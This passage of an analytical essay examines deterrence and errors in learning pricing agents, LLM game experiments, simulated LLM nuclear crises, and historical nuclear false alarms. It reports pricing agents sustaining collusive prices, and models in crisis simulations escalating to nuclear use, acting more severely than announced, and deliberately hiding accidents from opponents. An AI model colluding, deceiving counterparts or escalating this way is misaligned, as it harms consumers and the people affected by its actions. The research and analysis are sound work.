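Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price each period kept prices high when competing with one another. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and updated only periodically moved towards the competitive price.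 When the two designs competed, one agent could set a high price that the other regularly undercut, and both still charged more than cost. High prices can therefore last even when nothing deters undercutting.

### Taking the punishment away

If retaliation keeps prices high, removing it should lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) tried this with Q-learners in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. Their method, CURB, measures how much an agent's pricing differs after its rival sets a low price rather than a high one, and reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the difference. It also trains the agents on invented experiences in which undercutting goes unpunished.

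The penalty alone only partly reduced the extra profit, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. Together they cut it from 88 percent of the possible amount to less than 1 percent.

The penalty's partial success suggests that retaliation helped deter undercutting. So does the failure of the invented experiences on their own, since real losses after undercutting may have kept overriding them. But there were only five invented experiences per 100 periods, which may have been too few. The penalty also discourages any response to the rival's price, not just punishment, and Sivachandran and Paleja assumed, rather than tried to show, that Q-learners punish.

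An outside authority can deter high prices without any retaliation between the agents. Garra found that adding a warning about monitoring to the DeepSeek agents' prompts lowered their average price from 0.57 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Deducting expected damages from their profits lowered the average to 0.08, although the agents did not know the formula for the damages and showed no clear sign of recognising the penalty. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

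### Relying on learned retaliation

Suppose the designers of the two grid agents hoped that training would teach each agent to retaliate in proportion to an attack. If Calvano and colleagues are right, the designers could expect a limited and forgiving response to an attack, and would mainly need to check that it was strong enough to deter one. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the response depends on the particular pair of agents, so an update to one side's software could remove it, and the designers might not notice until an attack succeeded.

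In either case, a hand-written retaliation rule would be safer than a learned one. The designers should also test it with attacks of different sizes and lengths, harmless surprises, and unfamiliar opponents. They would have to train a learned rule in simulation, because no real grid could survive the hundreds of thousands of rounds that the pricing agents needed. The simulated opponent might behave differently from the real one.

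Occasional execution errors after training may do little damage. The frozen pairs of Q-learners took about five periods to recover from a forced price cut. If they took as long to recover from other mistakes, and each agent made one in 1 percent of periods, the pair would be away from its usual prices about 9 percent of the time, or about 1 percent of the time at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Tit-for-tat agents spend three quarters of their time in conflict at either error rate. But the Q-learners also started price wars after a rival raised its price, so agents like them might respond to a conciliatory move with a short conflict.

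Noise during training can prevent retaliation from developing. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave the market at random in their 2020 experiments, the algorithms punished price cuts only mildly, and cutting prices was often profitable.

Tran and Yu found a more extreme case in a simulated financial market, where random orders from other traders obscured what each agent was doing. The Q-learners traded cautiously and earned most of the extra profit a cartel could earn. When one was forced to trade aggressively, its profit rose and its rival did not respond. Noise had made aggressive orders look unprofitable during training, so the agents had stopped placing them. Agents trained to maximize only current profit, which the threat of punishment could not deter, traded even more cautiously.

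## Language models in games and simulated crises

In the standoff game, peace can collapse if the agents' choices are too imprecise. Researchers have begun to estimate this precision, λ, for language models.

### Estimates of precision

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, among other games. In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides how high a claim it will challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is true, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

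Five models gave enough usable answers for an estimate of λ. The third column uses λ to give the chance that a model picks the worse of two options that differ by one point.

| Model | λ in the bluffing game | Picks an option one point worse | Bluffs with a number of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 32% | 71% |
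| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 37% | 73% |

A point in the bluffing game has no fixed relation to a unit of damage in the standoff, so the models' λ values can't be compared directly with the minimum of 1.96 needed to keep the peace when c = 2 and d = 8. If the units were equal, none of these models would reach that minimum.

These figures may not even measure precision. The formula that rated each option used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, in which players received the number they claimed. The models that bluffed least tended to get the highest λ, so λ may partly measure how often a model tells the truth.

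The problem is clearer in the prisoner's dilemma, where the estimate of λ was zero for all six models with usable data. A λ of zero would normally mean that they chose at random, but they held in roughly 85 to 99.5 percent of rounds. Under the formula, striking was the better move in nearly every round against a cooperative partner. A model that almost always held therefore looked worse than random, and its estimate was zero because the method allowed nothing lower.

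Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested how well QRE predicted bluffs in games left out of the fitting. A single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted them better. For GPT-4o-mini, the fixed rate gave the model's actual choices a typical probability of 70 percent, while QRE gave them 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat λ as a summary of a model's choices in one game, not as a measure of its rationality.

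### Do copies of a model err together?

Ordinary QRE assumes that players make their random choices independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed a version that drops this assumption. It starts from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player its own action. The players know the odds of each pair, and neither can gain by disobeying. Correlated QRE lets players obey recommendations that are slightly bad for them, with a limit, called the slack, on the average loss from obeying each recommendation. Among the patterns of play within this limit, the theory predicts the one closest to uniform.

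In the standoff with c = 2 and d = 8, suppose each agent strikes 8 percent of the time. If the strikes are independent, an agent that strikes usually hits one that is holding. It would gain an average of 0.096 per round by holding instead, so this pattern needs a slack of at least 0.096. If three quarters of the strikes coincide, an agent about to strike knows that the other is probably striking too, so it does best to go ahead and the pattern needs no slack. A false alarm that reaches both sides can act like the mediator, because each side has good reason to respond if it expects the other to.

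Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary QRE with correlated QRE on twelve two-player games that Selten and Chmura had earlier tested on people. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, made 201,600 one-shot decisions in these games. Correlated QRE's prediction error was 57 percent lower than ordinary QRE's for people, but only 3 percent lower for pairs of models. The comparison also unfairly favored correlated QRE, because it had four adjustable numbers per game to ordinary QRE's one and both theories were tested on the data used to fit them. Neither theory described the models well. On the same measure, ordinary QRE's average error was about 26 times as large for pairs of models as for pairs of people.

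The experiment cannot show whether copies of the same model make correlated errors. Each model answered separately, with no shared signal and no information about its opponent, and the researchers assembled some of the pairs afterwards. Answers sampled separately to a fixed question are independent even when they come from the same model. Copies make correlated errors when the model is more likely to err in some situations than in others.

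Suppose a model strikes by mistake 1 percent of the time overall, and two copies face the same situation but draw their answers separately.

| Where the mistakes occur | Chance that both copies strike |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time in every situation | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% of the time in one situation in ten | 1 in 1,000 |
| Always, in one situation in a hundred | 1 in 100 |

Testing one situation many times measures the error rate there but cannot distinguish between these cases. A test for shared errors would have to present both copies with many different crises. The earlier finding that copies fail on the same missions suggests that real models are not close to the case in the first row.

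### Do costlier mistakes become rarer?

Neither study raised the stakes while keeping everything else the same, so neither directly shows whether stakes have an effect. The success of the fixed bluffing rate is some evidence that they don't, because a language model that weighed its payoffs should bluff more with some numbers than with others. Claude Haiku did vary its bluffing, but in the wrong direction, bluffing 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. This evidence is weak, since QRE may have predicted badly only because it used the wrong payoffs.

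The twelve games form six pairs. Within each pair the payoffs differ, but a player gains or loses the same amount by switching actions. If the chance of a mistake depended only on how much payoff it lost, the models would have played both games in a pair alike. In at least one pair they did not. Correlated QRE's advantage over ordinary QRE was 0.04 in one game and 0.11 in the other, on a scale where 0 is no advantage, and the difference is well beyond sampling error. Each theory makes the same predictions for both games, so the difference must come from how the models played.

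A prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model bluffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game to two models in three ways without changing the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original description, 67 percent under a formal one and 65 percent under a bare list of rules. Claude Haiku stayed between 58 and 59 percent under all three. The original description used the word "bluff" and gave an example, while the others displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so it is unclear which difference affected GPT-4o-mini. A designer who measured its error rate with one prompt and deployed it with another could misjudge that rate by a factor of eight.

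Making sampling less random had no obvious effect on how often Claude Haiku bluffed. It bluffed 57 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.3, where sampling strongly favours the most likely next words, and 55 percent at 1.0. Each figure comes from only ten games, and temperatures in between gave both higher and lower rates.

Newer models can be much more precise in simple games. In one game with three actions, Zhao and colleagues found that pairs drawn from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached the unique pure Nash equilibrium in 98 to 99 percent of plays. If the two players' mistakes were independent, each erred about 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. A standoff with c = 2 and d = 80 can remain stable at error rates up to 2.4 percent, so these models might stay at peace in it if their error rate carried over. It may not, because the game they played was a small table of payoffs with a single right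 answer.

### A broken opponent

The prisoner's dilemma in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study accidentally tested how models treat a faulty opponent. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Kimi K2 often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program recorded as a strike. This happened in 78 percent of Kimi K2's rounds, and its recorded rate of holding fell from 77 percent to 5 percent over the 15 rounds. In the study's first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun attributed the pattern to "strategic defection timing" and gave the model a λ of 1.10. They later found the empty answers and withdrew both claims.

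The only information the other models had was that their opponent kept striking. They could have protected themselves by striking back, but Kimi K2 finished ahead in every game against them. GPT-4o-mini faced Kimi K2 as one of seven opponents and held in 99.5 percent of all its rounds, so it can hardly have retaliated at all. A tit-for-tat agent would have retaliated after nearly every strike.

That much forgiveness would keep occasional errors from setting off a cycle of retaliation, but it would not deter anyone. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even among hostile opponents and did very badly as a result.

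The fault also shows how an agent's surrounding software can create execution errors. The strike came from the default a programmer had set for missing answers, not from the model's output. A default of "hold" would have made the same failure harmless.

### Nuclear crises between models

Research on language models in simulated crises began to attract attention in 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each game involved two fictional nuclear powers, with a model leading each. Every model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

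Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline: a test of an alliance, and two contests between a rising power and a declining one. The other four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns: a race for minerals, an expected nuclear first strike, a threat to overthrow the government, and a standoff modelled on Berlin.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, each of which had a hidden value and was described only in words.

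| Type of action | Options | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, withdrawal and surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats, up to a single tactical strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1000 |

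The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. After 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signals and threats, opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 25 percent of the time. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, Payne reports 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another.

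Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The 25 percent figure is not enough to show this without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. It also leaves out threats that kept an opponent from escalating further but did not make it back down. Comparing explicit threats, such as "if you do this, I will do that", is more informative. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually acted more consistently. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's, so a record of carrying out threats made little immediate difference.

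The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. In the standoff game, an agent that strikes first loses c, but in Payne's simulation the more aggressive side gained territory. Threats against cities had limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made the first use more valuable. All-out war ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, and a side that launched alone could win before its opponent retaliated. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave when aggression is rewarded than of whether they would be deterred by a threat that would leave them worse off for attacking.

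Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Theory predicts some change of this kind, because nobody can punish an attack after the last turn. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", which is close to an order to attack. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

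### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the model that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

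These execution errors differ from those in the standard theories. Myerson assumed that the most damaging mistakes are the rarest, but Payne's accidents were three times as likely when a model thought the situation was most dangerous. They also only made actions more severe, so no model stood down by mistake. This may be realistic for a crisis in which forces are on alert. The error rate was not small, with 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games, or about 15 percent of nuclear-level actions. That is close to the highest rate the program allowed, which suggests that the models often rated the risk as high and went ahead anyway.

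Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. In the government-overthrow scenario, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly backed away from its own threats, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 of 20, when it was losing, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned this into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In the first-strike scenario, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and an accident turned it into an all-out attack. Gemini chose the third all-out attack deliberately.

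Claude threatened cities, two steps below all-out war, ten times but never went beyond that level. Payne attributes this to a firm limit in its reasoning, but Claude was also lucky that no accident pushed it further. If accidental escalations of one, two and three steps were equally likely, each turn at that level carried a 3 to 10 percent chance of all-out war, or a 29 to 65 percent chance over ten turns. An agent's refusal to choose all-out war offers limited protection if the agent keeps choosing actions close to it.

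Models were informed of their own accidents and invited to consider explaining what had happened, but none told its opponent that an action had been unintended. Some treated silence as an advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe how misunderstandings of this kind can trap two peaceful sides in conflict.

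Payne calls the opponents' assumption that escalation was deliberate a fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are the cause. Against Claude, though, the assumption was usually a sound guess. Above the lowest nuclear levels, Claude's actions were more severe than announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. If accidents affected 10 percent of its actions at these levels, they would explain only about one in six of the cases where it exceeded its announcement. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its announcements in only about 10 percent of turns, so an accident was a more plausible explanation when it did.

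The simulation also encouraged suspicion. Each model saw a record of its opponent's recent announcements and actions, in which the program labelled a large nuclear surprise as a "major escalation" beyond what the opponent had announced. The program did not distinguish accidents from deception. It kept all such surprises in a separate "betrayal memory" after ordinary events had dropped out of the record, and reduced their weight by about 15 percent per turn.

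Misjudgement also had causes other than accidents. In 6 to 11 percent of forecasts, depending on the model, the opponent's action was at least 200 points more severe than predicted, which is more than the gap between all-out conventional war and a nuclear demonstration.

### Would the same model do the same thing again?

Payne ran only 21 games across seven scenarios and six pairings, too few to show how much a model's behaviour would vary in repeated runs of the same crisis. Two copies of Claude reached a knockout in seven turns of a power struggle, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of an alliance test without going beyond nuclear signalling. The difference could come from the models, the scenarios or chance.

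The models were also playing roles. One leader's profile called him unpredictable and "prone to dramatic gestures", and Gemini repeatedly described its unpredictability as a tool. This may reflect the script more than a tendency that would appear in other work. Nobody was at risk, and a model that recognised the exercise as fiction had no reason to treat a nuclear attack as a catastrophe. Newer versions have replaced all three models, as Payne expected. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini, the model whose bluffing depended heavily on wording, so nobody can repeat that comparison exactly.

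Some of these problems are straightforward to fix. Tran and Yu copied a running market to see how a pricing agent would respond to a forced price cut. A researcher could likewise make many copies of a simulated crisis just before an accident, let the accident happen in half of them, and run them all. The difference in outcomes between the halves would be the effect of the accident, and the variation within each half would show how consistently the model behaves. Repeating the test with rarer accidents, and with rules that punish a lone attacker, would make it much more like the standoff game.

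## Nuclear false alarms

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis with and without an accident, but not a real nuclear alert, so the best evidence on real alerts is the official record of a few false alarms, most of it American and from the years around 1980. The record centres on NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks on North America. NORAD used satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile in flight. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve command centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

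### Thousands of alarms, four conferences

Duty officers at the four posts discussed unusual sensor data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference, which would include the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, gives the number of conferences of each type since the start of 1979. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's figures for all of 1980.

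| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 | All of 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,815 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 149 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No missile attack conference had been held by October 1980. The routine conferences dealt with harmless events the sensors had detected and with changes to the sensors. Marsh attributes the growth in possible threats to more sensitive equipment, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the counts are a poor measure of how error-prone the system was.

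Only four alarms in those two years reached senior officers. Two came from real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to a White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

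In the other two cases, in November 1979 and June 1980, there was nothing in the sky. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. But the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that officers kept the alarm below that level.

### Attacks that existed only on screens

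On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computers, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes. Screens showed about 1,400 missiles approaching, according to records published by the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the alarm was so convincing because the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at more than one command post, so it did not look like a local fault, although the same computer was feeding all of them.

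At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers then checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing. The test data ran for three minutes. According to a declassified report held by the National Security Archive, the conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack.

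Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software under test had passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A worn-out 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a command post might see 2 missiles, then none, then 200.

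SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. When its officers telephoned NORAD, the staff there had no sign of an attack, but they could not see what their own equipment was sending. SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles, which showed no attack. The numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had recognised the data as false within minutes. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already started its launch procedure.

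Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One well-known story about these alarms probably has the wrong date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 by a call reporting 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour of the call and the 2s in the missile counts fit the June 1980 alarm better.

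Both false alarms were perception errors that arose between the sensors and the screens, so officers could still check the screens against the sensors. Proper equilibrium assumes that more harmful mistakes are rarer, but a chip wears out at the same rate regardless of what its message might set off.

NORAD responded by building a separate test site for $16 million, changing the format of its test messages and adding a display of what it was sending. The Joint Chiefs issued instructions, now held by the National Security Archive, not to move forces on unconfirmed computer-generated warnings. These measures dealt with known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

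### Sunlight and a research rocket

A satellite sensor set off a false alarm in the Soviet missile warning system on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed, and the system signalled the launch of five missiles.

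Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, decided the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. His commanders had told him to expect a massive strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut. Forden estimates that each of the four best-known false alarms, including this one, probably lasted less than ten minutes. Satellites caused this alarm, whereas they helped to dispel the other three.

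Petrov's reasoning suited this fault. It would have led to the wrong conclusion in November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles. It could also lead an officer to dismiss an attack that opened with a single missile, a possibility that worried Russian officers in 1995.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It reached 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. Russian radar crews thought it resembled a Trident missile fired from a submarine to explode high above Russia and blind its radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, but people misidentified it.

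Further tracking showed that the rocket was moving away from Russia. Forden adds that Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields and must have shown that no mass launch was under way. According to most accounts, the alarm lasted a few minutes, though one Russian newspaper reported that the crisis lasted about half an hour.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the 1995 alarm was. In Russia Matters' collection *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a former CIA officer calls it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He says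 Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. The 1995 case is therefore good evidence that a lost message can cause a false alarm, but weak evidence of how close such an alarm can bring a state to launching.

### Why a good sensor gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, which is slightly less than once a year. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 percent a year, or one in 876,000 in any given hour. Bayes's rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

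P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

= (0.99/876,000) / (0.99/876,000 + 1/10,000), or about 1.1 percent.

About 89 alarms in every 90 are false, although the sensor is wrong in only one hour in 10,000. There are so many hours without an attack that this small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis with a 1 percent chance of attack within the week, an alarm from the same sensor would have a 37 percent chance of being real.

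In the standoff with c = 2 and d = 80, where the tolerated error rate is 2.4 percent, an agent should therefore hold after an alarm in quiet times and strike after one in a crisis. The grid agents, whose tolerated rate is 71 percent, should hold in both cases.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He distinguished a system that is prone to accidents from one that is prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents, but those bombers would survive a surprise attack, so their commanders could wait when an alarm was ambiguous. The opponent, knowing this, would have less reason to fear a hasty decision. Better warning and better protection can both preserve the ability to retaliate, but a force that depends on warning has to act on it quickly.

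### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose a second sensor works just as well, and the operators believe an alarm only if both sensors sound in the same hour. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only one hour in 100 million. The pair catches 98 percent of attacks instead of 99, a small loss in exchange for far fewer false alarms. This benefit disappears quickly if some faults affect both sensors.

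| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance that a double alarm is real | Average time between false double alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 11,400 years |
| 1% | 53% | 113 years |
| 10% | 10% | 11 years |
| All | 1.1% | 14 months |

If only one in a hundred false alarms is shared by both sensors, an alarm from both is only slightly more likely to be real than false. More accurate sensors would do little to change that unless they also had fewer shared faults.

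The American system paired satellites with radars because they detect different physical effects, a principle that engineers called dual phenomenology. Cloud reflections that fool an infrared satellite should not fool a radar. Barrett's RAND Corporation study, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, points out two gaps in this protection. Pairing sensors cannot screen out faults that arise after the data leave them, such as the failed chip. It also does not help when both sensors correctly detect a real missile launched for a harmless or non-nuclear purpose. An American long-range missile with a conventional warhead could look like a nuclear one to both sensors.

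### From yearly risk to lifetime risk

If the chance of accidental war is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent and n at 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. This is less than 50 percent, the sum of the yearly chances, because a 50-year period with several wars is counted only once.

If the risk of an accidental nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 4.9 percent. At 3.8 percent a year, roughly the highest constant rate still compatible with 77 years without such a war, the chance is 86 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both a fairly safe arrangement and one likely to fail within 50 years.

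Uncertainty about the yearly risk of war also affects the long-term risk. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent, it averages 1 percent, but the chance of war over 50 years is 33 percent, compared with 39.5 percent if the yearly risk is known to be 1 percent.

### Estimates of accidental war

In a thesis, Marsh used NORAD data to try to estimate the risk under two policies. Under launch on warning, the president might retaliate after an alarm from one type of sensor. Under launch under attack, satellites and radars must both confirm the attack. NORAD held six threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1983, about one a year, and Marsh used that as the rate of serious false alarms.

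At one false alarm a year, the average wait for an accidental war under launch on warning could be as short as one year, if the president chose to retaliate each time. Under launch under attack, a second false alarm would have to begin while there was still time to launch in response to the first. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Marsh allowed 3 minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27/525,600, so the average wait is about 19,500 years.

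Marsh presented both figures as lower bounds, but the second is a lower bound only if the sensors fail independently. If one false alarm in a hundred appeared on both types of sensor, the wait would fall to about 100 years. The model also fits the data badly, because the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were not sensor failures.

The president would have little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm. In Marsh's model, an attack with long-range missiles leaves the president about 17 to 20 minutes to decide after the conferences. An attack from a submarine near the coast leaves two and a half minutes, or none if the second sensor is slow to confirm.

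Barrett models the possible paths to an accidental war as fault trees, which start with the disaster and work backwards through the events that could produce it. The model roughly adds the probabilities of events when any one of them is enough, and multiplies them when all must happen. The tree for a launch after a false alarm has one branch for periods of crisis and another for periods of calm. In each, a false alarm must occur, officers must promote it to a high-level warning, and leaders must respond by launching.

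NORAD's records give rough values for the first two inputs. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 display conferences on possible threats, about 143 a year, and six threat assessment conferences, 0.6 percent as many. The result depends mostly on the third input, the probability that leaders would launch after such an alarm, which nobody has been able to measure. None of the six alarms led to a launch, but at the 95 percent confidence level that is compatible with any probability up to 39 percent. If the probability were one in 1,000, the risk of war would be about 0.09 percent a year, or 4 percent over 50 years. If it were one in ten, the risk would be 8 percent a year, and a war within 50 years would be almost certain.

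Barrett adds another route, in which a minor alarm during a crisis is still unresolved when leaders have to decide. Suppose 143 minor alarms occur each year and their resolution times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes. About one alarm every 5,100 years would outlast the 27 minutes available in an attack with long-range missiles, but about 1.6 a year would outlast the 9 minutes available in a submarine attack. Cutting the available time to a third therefore makes such alarms about 8,000 times more common. The size of this increase is less certain than its direction, because a distribution with more long delays would make it smaller, and officers may well resolve alarms faster when they have less time.

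Barrett also models a false signal from "Dead Hand", the Soviet system officially called Perimeter. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic. If it lost contact with the political and military leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles across the country. The system's development since the early 1990s remains largely secret.

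Such a system would launch by mistake only if several of its checks failed together, so a single false alarm is less dangerous. But one event, such as a conventional attack on a command centre, could both cut communications and look like the start of a nuclear war. The crew would then be the remaining safeguard, and they would have little information and might believe their government was dead.

Perimeter might also have reduced the risk of war, because leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This lowers d in the standoff game. Whether the system makes accidental war more or less likely overall depends on how often it would fail and how much more patient it makes the leaders, and both are unknown.

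### Luck or working safeguards?

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) that prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain why no false alarm has led to nuclear war. Hart and Goldwater had reached a similar conclusion about June 1980. In their account, people correctly evaluated the false data that the machines produced, and many more steps stood between starting the bombers' engines and sending them to attack. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned President Carter that a further malfunction could cause another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

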